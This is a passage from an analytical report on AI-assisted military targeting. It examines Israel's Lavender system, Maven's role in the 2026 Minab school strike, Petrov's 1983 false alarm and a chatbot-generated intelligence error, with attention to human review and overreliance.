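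The officers' figure for Lavender's error rate, about 10%, comes from a single check. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved the list for general use. A sample that size can give a decent estimate of the error rate at one threshold, but the estimate isn't valid for a lower threshold. If the rate had held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed. The true number was probably higher, since the list reached 37,000 names when the criteria were loose.

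The 90% accuracy figure also depends on who counted as Hamas. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally broad definition, they would have marked some civilians as correctly identified militants.

### What the reviewer checked

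B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking that the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant Lavender had probably made a mistake. Other sources also said this was the only check on the identity of suspected junior militants. They said their superiors expected them to treat Lavender's output much like an order and did not require them to look at the underlying intelligence.

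The voice check missed the most common error because it tested only whether the person using the phone was male. B. said most mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. Spending 20 minutes on the same check instead of 20 seconds would not have caught more of these cases.

B.'s account suggests that the check was so short because the army had decided junior targets did not merit more effort, rather than because there were too many names. He said he reviewed dozens a day, and even 100 names at 20 seconds each would take only 33 minutes, though he may have had plenty of other work. Another officer defended the army's decision to Abraham, arguing that in war nobody has time to investigate every low-ranking suspect and that the army should accept some errors.

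The 20 seconds covered only part of the decision to strike. Permission still depended on a separate estimate of civilian harm, and tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" then alerted officers when the man seemed to be at home.

B. also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. Grieving reviewers may well have judged worse than the software. But people in the same state of mind also chose the threshold, and the software could not correct for that.

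### The military's account

The Israeli military rejected these claims in a statement that the Guardian published in full, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said the output was not a list of operatives it could attack. It also said that its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike.

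The military's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with a public talk that the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave in February 2023. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The denial could still be literally true if "Lavender" is the name of a database that stores another program's scores, but the effect on the people listed would be much the same.

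The military's claim about independent examination is compatible with the officers' testimony in one respect, because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, reconciles the two accounts in roughly this way and notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review.

Elliott also tests the claim with arithmetic, but his numbers fit it poorly. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. That gives nearly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, which is hurried but far longer than 20 seconds. Those 100 hours also came before the army approved Lavender's list for general use. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied under the article that a lawyer does not have to review every target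 file, so the number of lawyers is weak evidence of whether a force is reckless.

### Was the review really seconds long?

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect". They say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only Dwoskin's article, which partly supports these claims.

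Her sources told The Washington Post that vetting a target from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, which contradicts any claim that every review lasted seconds. But at the start of the war, the military cut the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, the same check B. described. This person thought it acceptable in wartime to halve the intelligence work, but said the military sometimes cut all of it.

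The article therefore shows that practice varied, and gives no reason to think B. was wrong about his own work. Variation is also unsurprising given the length of the list and the size of the staff. The target centre had about 300 soldiers. If all of them had vetted names for 12 hours a day, five-hour reviews of 37,000 people would have taken more than seven weeks, while three-minute reviews would have taken about six hours. A force that wanted to use the whole list within weeks had to check most names only lightly.

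The second half of the footnote is more persuasive, but it does not conflict with the first reports. Abraham had already described the threshold, the sample check and the accepted error rate. Commanders who accept a 10% error rate in advance can tell reviewers not to look for the errors, which leads to short reviews.

The reviewers' orders also affect whether their reliance on Lavender counts as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues treat over-reliance as human error unless procedures instruct operators to follow recommendations without critical thinking. If the testimony is accurate, Lavender's reviewers fall under that exception, and training them to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless their orders also changed.

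### Control through limits set in advance

The permitted number of civilian deaths probably affected more strikes than the check on names. Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each suspected junior militant. According to B., the limit dropped to five after the first week. The lower limit blocked strikes on men whom reviewers had already approved, and officers found it hard to attack because a whole family at home would exceed it. The limit later went up again.

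The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* broadly supports this account. Officers familiar with the orders confirmed to the newspaper that the military had raised the limit on how many civilians each strike could endanger. It had also removed a daily limit on the total across all strikes.

An article in The Cipher Brief defending the Israeli rules argues that critics misread these limits, because a limit only determines which level of command may approve a strike. The article adds that a strike below the limit can still be disproportionate, and that commanders cancelled or suspended many proposals they had the power to approve. The legal point seems right. But if a higher limit lets a more junior officer approve a strike that might kill 15 people, a senior officer no longer has to review it.

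Limits also depend on the accuracy of the estimates that staff compare with them. One soldier told The Washington Post that analysts estimated occupancy by district for a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. They used phones connected to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were still there, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed green and the file could go to a commander. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. A district average can also hide a crowded building. If 200 of 1,000 residents remain, the district shows green even when all 200 are sheltering in one building.

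B. also described pressure to produce targets, saying that superiors shouted at his team to bring more. Another source added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to have made. His account suggests that commanders did not fully control the system by choosing which confidence levels to accept, since junior officers could also add people to the tracking list.

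Reviewers later in the process stopped some strikes. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military whom Elliott cites, says that lawyers and commanders at times rejected the machine's proposals. These rejections could spare individual people or buildings, but they could not change the threshold that had put thousands of others on the list. The people who set the threshold, the limit on civilian deaths and the demand for targets therefore had much of the control, and a record of who approved each strike would largely omit their decisions.

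Ben Daniel, who calls the campaign a genocide, goes further, arguing that approval of each strike gave the bombing legal cover and that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The evidence on thresholds supports the first claim better than the second. The air force struck 3,600 targets in four days before it adopted Lavender's list, and The Washington Post reports that the campaign first drew on a bank of targets compiled over many years. AI clearly helped the military keep up that pace, but it is uncertain how much the bombing would have slowed without it.

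### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence is less informative about how officers review targets now. AP (2025) found from internal company data that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the October attack. These are commercial tools, separate from Lavender, and the figure measures how much the military used them, not what anyone did with the output.

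In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast recorded about two years into the war, Abraham said that confirming the target was male remained the only check on names for many months. That is longer than the "certain times" in Dwoskin's report, and the two accounts may describe different units. Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary, *NAZA*, added more testimony from soldiers in September 2026. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage.

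The introduction to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, also from September 2026, says that Lavender is still in use and searches for targets in Lebanon as well as Gaza. The introduction gives no current threshold or review time. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, pointed out that nobody could fully verify the reports unless the military opened its systems to outsiders.

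## The Maven system and the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. US records still listed the building as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and Palantir's Maven Smart System had recommended the site for attack that day. This error was much easier to find than a mistake by the Lavender system in Gaza, because the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Lavender's reviewers had to judge whether a stranger belonged to an armed group, which is hard even with plenty of time.

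The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most public information about the targeting process therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, and their accounts differ in places.

### From nomination to strike in one system

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Palantir has since turned it into a much broader product. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains how it works, drawing on a speech by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data, and combines them into a single picture of the battlefield.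 Staff can ask for targets of a given kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. For a chosen target, the software proposes the friendly unit best placed to strike and drafts a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. An officer then selects a strike package by clicking on a screen. After the attack, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

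Stanley said that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for this work. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that planning a strike by clicking and dragging in one program cuts hours or days to minutes. This saves time on assembling, ranking and matching targets, but none of those steps checks whether a building still matches its record. A force could use the saved time to check its records, but only if someone decides to do so.

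Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had used Maven in combat before. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks harm to civilians, reports that the command's chief technology officer credited Maven with helping to identify targets for earlier strikes in Iraq. The US military had not previously said publicly that Maven helped identify targets for individual strikes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, where the wrong label came from a database, not an image model.

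Reports disagree about what language models do inside Maven. Klare writes that the Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude in late 2024 and that commanders can use the combined system to generate and rank target lists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Albergotti describes a narrower role, scanning and summarising documents, and thinks language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. These accounts could be consistent if Claude helped retrieve and rank sites already in US databases. None of them shows that Claude handled the Minab file. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and other companies instead.

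### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the IRGC base inside one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026 that found builders appear to have finished the walls and entrances by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings.

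At least one US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019. But the analyst's software had no link to MIDB, the main database that US forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Outdated target data were also a problem before Maven was used as a targeting platform. In the mid-2010s, some US target data in Syria were already 10 or 20 years old.

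Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after the conversion, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery they used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls, the pitch and the playground markings were already there, so its age alone would not explain the mistake. A reviewer who opens a file labelled "naval facility" may confirm that the building is still standing without asking whether the navy still uses it. Albergotti similarly argues that reviewers who did not compare new photographs with older ones had little reason to doubt the label.

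The error then passed into the strike plan. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing The New York Times, says that Central Command officers created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that a US official told AP the target developers did not know the building was a school.

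### Warnings that users expected and warnings that commanders bypassed

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. Staff entered the Minab site into the system along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey notes that it is unclear why.

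This resembles an error of omission. People, not Maven, had labeled the school as a base, and some users apparently took the lack of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. The Patriot director in 2003 was similarly mistaken about what his system would do. Giving Maven's users a short list of the checks it did not perform might have removed this false reassurance.

Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports, citing CNN's sources, that databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway, for what two sources called "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly prompted staff to re-verify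 old intelligence.

Both accounts can be true. The alerts may not have carried over from the target-development platform to Maven, or commanders may have dismissed alerts that more junior users never saw. No published account establishes which happened, and the explanation for the failure depends on the answer. A user who assumes that all is well because no alert appears is relying too much on the software, whereas a commander who sees the alert and goes ahead has decided that speed is worth the risk, a decision that a better alert might not change.

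Common Dreams' summary of the CNN report describes messages to senior officials about the intelligence behind the target list, which suggests that the warnings covered many sites. If so, they gave commanders a good reason to order fresh checks but did not help them find the one building that had become a school.

### The strike and the number of people killed

The strikes across Iran began at 9:45 local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). School staff began calling parents to collect their children at around 10:00, and the provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45. Fragments at the site and video from the neighbouring base pointed to Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate them. According to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse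 America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, acknowledged on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a US missile.

Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to more than 180. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and told AP that the total lay between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157, while Shalev reports that the Minab prosecutor counted 156. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. AP reports this as the total, but CNN reports it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. Human Rights Watch cites Iranian authorities who told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. The Airwars figure has the firmest basis because its researchers identified the victims, although they may have missed some.

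### How long would it take to review 1,000 targets?

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cooper described the assault as nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Officials involved in the Pentagon review said this pace left less time for additional confirmations.

Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets doesn't show how long reviewers had for each one (it gives 86 seconds), because many were fixed sites that staff had prepared as targets long before the war. Albergotti's sources think the Minab base came from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would normally have looked at the base again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The pace of the war probably caused harm earlier, while staff were rushing to put together the first day's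 list.

Suppose a reviewer had spent 30 minutes making a fresh check of each target, comparing a recent satellite image with an older one, searching the internet and looking for notes in unconnected databases. A thousand targets would have taken 500 person-hours, or 50 hours for a team of ten. The table shows how the total changes with the assumed time per target.

| Assumed time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Time for ten people | Time for one person |
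|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 83 | 8 hours each | 83 hours, or about 2 working weeks |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 50 hours each | 500 hours, or about 12 working weeks |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 200 hours each | 2,000 hours, or about 50 working weeks |

Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one before the war, and similar teams across the Defense Department had lost about 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. At 30 minutes per target, ten people could have checked the first-day list in little more than a week, while one person would have had to start in early December to finish before the war began.

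But a five-minute check of a public map might well have found this school, and one person could have checked all 1,000 targets that way in about two weeks. The staff cuts made a thorough review impractical, but they don't explain why nobody did a quick one. Others, including imagery analysts and military lawyers, could also have done the quick check. A larger civilian-harm team would not have helped if nobody sent it the files. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site before the strike, and EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg traced this to decisions about the team's role as well as to the cuts.

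The cuts also affected the lists of places that US forces must not attack. AP reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth slashed the size of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created at Congress's direction. The office then stopped updating its "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and religious buildings. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there and, according to ProPublica, a former special operations targeting specialist, said that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date. The cuts therefore halted work to fix an existing problem.

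Preparation before a war helps less as the fighting goes on. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If every target had needed a new 30-minute check, the checks would have taken about 14 people working 12-hour shifts every day. The actual workload was probably smaller, because some of the later targets must also have come from lists drawn up before the war.

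### People, software or both

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. On the evidence so far, the denial is plausible, but it does not conflict with the finding of overreliance, because users can believe that software does more than its contract specifies even when it works as specified.

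After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it is hard to judge how well they work without knowing how many anomalies they miss. They could also encourage the assumption that misled users before the strike. Once Maven flags some stale records, users have more reason to treat an unflagged record as safe, which will be a mistake whenever the contrary evidence is in a database that Maven cannot search.

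Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. This account is right about the origin of the label, since people had left it uncorrected for years before anyone put the site into Maven. But Albergotti's article appeared less than three weeks after the strike, and much of it describes what reviewers would normally have done. His sources also compared human analysts with a hypothetical AI that searches the internet for signs of a school, whereas the officials who later spoke to Bloomberg described Maven as Central Command used it.

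Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) rejects the division between human error and AI. Legal researcher Natali Gbele argues that target verification usually depends on a chain of collection, analysis and classification rather than a single decision, and that software can influence the early steps even when a person makes the final choice. A system that processes large volumes of data can spread an outdated label quickly, and users may trust the label more because the system selected and presented it. Gbele wrote in April, when Maven's role was still uncertain, and the later reports about users who expected warnings support her argument. Her concern about opacity fits the case less well, because nobody needed to understand a model's internal workings to see that the record was old.

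According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, holds commanders responsible and says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in Minab. He is probably right, but that does not contradict the accounts that blame overreliance on Maven.

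The size of Maven's contribution to the strike on the school is unknown, because the published evidence does not show how high Maven ranked the site or how many candidates it left out. Without Maven, the same record could have misled a staff that worked with paper files, but a slower staff might have produced a shorter list for the first day, and the site might not have been on it.

### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

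On 17 September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an AP report carried by Gulf News, the experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that was aimed at the base next door and missed.

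The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and the mission found that the United States had failed to do so. It considered the failure worse than negligence because US forces struck while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This finding fits CNN's account of bypassed warnings better than the explanation that users trusted Maven too much, since those users would not have known of the risk. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply, so it presumably had to infer what US officers knew from other evidence.

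The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States also relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The accounts that describe the site as a routine target from an old list do not mention this intelligence. Both versions could be correct if a recent report placed the commander at the base and the old record counted the school as part of it. In that case, confirming that he was there would not have revealed that the building was a school.

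The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. In the statements AP reported, they criticized the Human Rights Council and Iran's conduct but did not dispute any specific fact about Minab.

The Pentagon's inquiry is an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, a fact-finding procedure ordered by a commander. Lawfare reports that its leader is a general from outside the chain of command of those involved. CNN's sources said that he submitted his findings to Central Command in April 2026, and a US official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth to name a release date by 26 October, but as of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced one.

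CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. As of early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official said that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it, but another source said that both could have been done at once. Most Maven users had no official account of how the system had contributed to a serious error, so they had little basis for adjusting their trust in it.

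### Where a commander could have discovered the error

| Stage | What could have exposed the error | What officials and journalists have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reviews of the record | Images of the new walls, entrance and playground | Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database |
| Target development | Alerts about old intelligence | Senior commanders bypassed them |
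| Target vetting | A fresh check of the intelligence behind the target | It is unclear whether Central Command requested one |
| Civilian-harm review | A current no-strike list or an internet search | No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site |
| Maven's recommendation | The age of the underlying record | Some users expected Maven to flag stale records |
| The last 24 to 48 hours | A comparison of new and old satellite images | It is unclear whether anyone requested one |

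A commander could not have asked for the 2019 note without knowing that it existed. If CNN's sources are right, the alerts were the clearest missed opportunity, because they reached people with the authority to stop a strike and gave them a specific reason to doubt the intelligence. Target vetting was another missed opportunity. The Decoder cites a former senior intelligence official who found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. The age of the site's record was a reason to request vetting, regardless of the label.

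A commander with no knowledge of machine learning could have asked how old the record was and when someone had last compared it with a new image. Völkerrechtsblog notes that officers are expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, when information from the Defense Intelligence Agency is out of date. Nobody can personally ask these questions about 1,000 targets, but a commander can order staff to hold back every target with an old record until someone has checked it again.

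Holding off on striking even a fixed building would have carried more military risk than usual on the first day of a surprise attack, and more still if planners believed that a senior Iranian officer was inside and might leave. But staff could have checked the building's use days earlier, since it had been a school for years and would not change while they waited for news of the officer. AP says Iranian state media announced at 10:15 on the morning of the strike that schools were closing across the country, which was probably too late for the news to reach anyone who could stop the missiles.

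## Two false alarms that people stopped, in 1983 and 2026

The school in Minab stayed on a target list because nobody corrected an old record before the missile strike. In two other cases, people caught a false warning in time. In September 1983 a Soviet officer judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In spring 2026 US officials called off the boarding of a Chinese ship after they traced the intelligence behind it to a chatbot error.

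### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow for the satellite early-warning system Oko. Its satellites were designed to detect the infrared light of rocket exhaust. Shortly after midnight, Oko reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile, and soon afterwards it reported four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations with Washington were already very tense, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

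Like Aegis and Patriot, Oko applied criteria that engineers had set, so it was not AI in the modern sense. The generally accepted explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflected off high-altitude clouds at an angle that lined up with a satellite's elongated orbit, and the system classified the glare as missile exhaust.

A missile from the United States would have arrived in less than half an hour, and Petrov's superiors needed part of that time to make their own decision. By most accounts, he decided within about five minutes. He later said he became sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had hit.

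In interviews Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt. Soviet officers expected an American first strike to be massive, so an attack with five missiles made little sense to him. Oko was new, and he did not fully trust it. The alert had also passed through some 30 layers of verification faster than he thought plausible. Ground-based radars, which did not depend on the satellites, showed no missiles.

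The radar evidence was the only independent check among these, but it probably came too late to shape Petrov's first judgement. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. Suppose, for illustration, that the radars would miss a real attack one time in 20. If they detected nothing once the missiles should have been in view, the probability of an attack would fall from 50% to about 5%. But ground radar cannot detect missiles below the horizon, so it would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either, and the odds at that point would have stayed at 50-50. If Petrov did decide within five minutes, he relied mostly on what he knew about the system and about American strategy.

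Petrov's reasoning about strategy could have been wrong, since a real attack might begin with a few missiles aimed at command posts. His choice is still easier to defend than the alternative. If he had dismissed a real attack, the radars would probably have revealed the mistake before impact, though with much less time left to respond. Reporting a false alarm as real might have led his superiors to launch missiles that nobody could recall.

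### What Petrov had the power to decide

Petrov's job was to judge the satellite warning and report it. He could not launch anything, and the Soviet leadership, advised by the General Staff, would decide whether to retaliate. He is often called the man who saved the world, but Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed this in 2006. It said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have used nuclear weapons based on a single system without confirmation from radars, intelligence and other sources.

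That may well describe the rules, but nobody can say how likely the leadership would have been to launch if Petrov, the duty officer, had confirmed an attack and left them minutes to respond. He removed one dangerous input to their decision by not confirming it.

Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. In some, he withheld the warning while he waited for other evidence. In others, he phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. In this report's terms, the first would be a challenge and the second an override, made while he still thought the attack might be real. He did not clearly disobey orders, though writers often say he did. He recalled that the protocol told him to go by the computer's readout, but his duties included judging whether a warning was false.

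Accounts also differ on what happened to Petrov afterwards. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence units and made the incident public in the 1990s, said the service had duly noted Petrov's correct actions. Petrov said his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for leaving the duty log blank during the alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. If he remembered correctly, even an officer who rightly rejected a warning had reason to regret it. Most of this testimony dates from a decade or more after the event, so the exact timing and the order of Petrov's reasons are somewhat uncertain.

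### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes the second case. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

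According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other emissions, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up this conclusion in the military's usual format for intelligence reports. Officials looked closely at the underlying intelligence only just before the planned operation, which they then stopped.

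CNN relied on anonymous sources, and some details have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the passage that attributes these details to the sources.

| Detail | Sources who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
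| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* attributes the description of the chatbot's error to CNN's sources but does not say how many gave it. Schuler writes that the Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP carried by The Straits Times, says US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request either. These articles all repeat CNN's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

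CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The claim about war is also one person's opinion. The Maritime Executive is more restrained and says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident that could have escalated.

### How a finished report hides a guess

An officer who reads an intelligence report needs to know which statements are collected facts and which are inferences. A line in a manifest is a collected fact about what the shipper declared. An analyst's view of what the goods are for is an inference, and the officer can ask the analyst to defend it. A chatbot's answer is also an inference, but the analyst who passes it on may have no reasons to give beyond the answer itself.

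Rewriting can erase these differences. The wording below is invented to show how it might happen.

| Stage | Text | What a reader can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | "Industrial valves, 40 crates" | What the shipper declared |
| Chatbot's answer | "Valves of this kind could be used in uranium enrichment" | That this is a possible use |
| Formatted report | "The vessel is carrying components for a nuclear weapons program" | The conclusion, stated as fact |
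| Commander's brief | "Nuclear components aboard, boarding team ready" | The conclusion and a proposed action |

The word "could" disappears as each step makes the text more useful to a busy reader, and nobody has to lie for this to happen. In the real case, the chatbot may have stated its conclusion flatly from the start, leaving no doubt for the formatting to remove. The second use of AI still mattered, because it put the claim in a format that officers were used to trusting. Schuler writes that this format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

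Officers once had some reason to trust that format. When a person had to write the report, its polish was weak evidence that someone had spent hours with the material and might have noticed a problem. A language model can produce the same polish in seconds from a wrong answer, so the format no longer indicates how much work went into the content. The classified material may also have misled readers. When a report draws on intercepts, readers can assume that one of them mentions nuclear components, even though the chatbot only had intercepts among its inputs.

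The press coverage contains a small example of the same problem. CNN wrote that officials dug into a report that a special operations analyst had put together. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI generated the report. It also attributes the detail about aircraft to "the two other sources", although one of CNN's two sources for that detail had also described the boarding party. A reader of only this version would be wrong about who made the discovery and would count four sources for the preparations instead of three.

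To find this error, an officer would have had to ask which document identified the cargo as nuclear components, and then read it. An officer who believes the statement came from collected intelligence has little reason to ask. Asking how old the record was, which would have helped most in Minab, would not have exposed this error, because the intelligence on the ship may have been current.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' view of a situation and their nuclear decisions. It recommends that leaders of nuclear-armed states examine conventional platforms and sensors as well as the nuclear command system. The incident with the Chinese ship supports that advice. Most lists of nuclear systems would not include a chatbot on one analyst's computer, yet its answer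 about nuclear weapons nearly led one nuclear power to board another's ship.

### Why the two interventions worked

Petrov had doubts before the alarm sounded. He was an engineer, he knew Oko was new, and he had an idea of what a real attack would look like. Nothing in CNN's account suggests officers had similar doubts about the report on the ship. Lillis and Cohen write that it "immediately set off alarm bells", and The Maritime Executive says commanders treated it as accurate. If they did not know the analyst had used a chatbot, they could hardly have doubted it.

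Reliance on language models may also make prior doubt less common among analysts. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that experienced analysts may have less incentive to use the "gut feeling" strategies that help them identify rare exceptions. Petrov described his own decision in much the same words. But a gut feeling is only as reliable as the experience behind it, and an analyst who dismissed every surprising chatbot answer would also dismiss the correct ones.

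The officials who stopped the boarding in 2026 could compare the report with the intelligence that the analyst had given the chatbot. Petrov could not check the material behind his warning in this way. He had the computer's verdict and whatever his staff could see on their screens, and he could not inspect the clouds. The intelligence the officials checked was not strictly independent evidence, since the report came from the same data, and the published accounts do not mention a new source on the cargo. Checking it was enough because the error was in the inference drawn from the data. If the manifest itself had been forged, checking it would have made the false claim look stronger.

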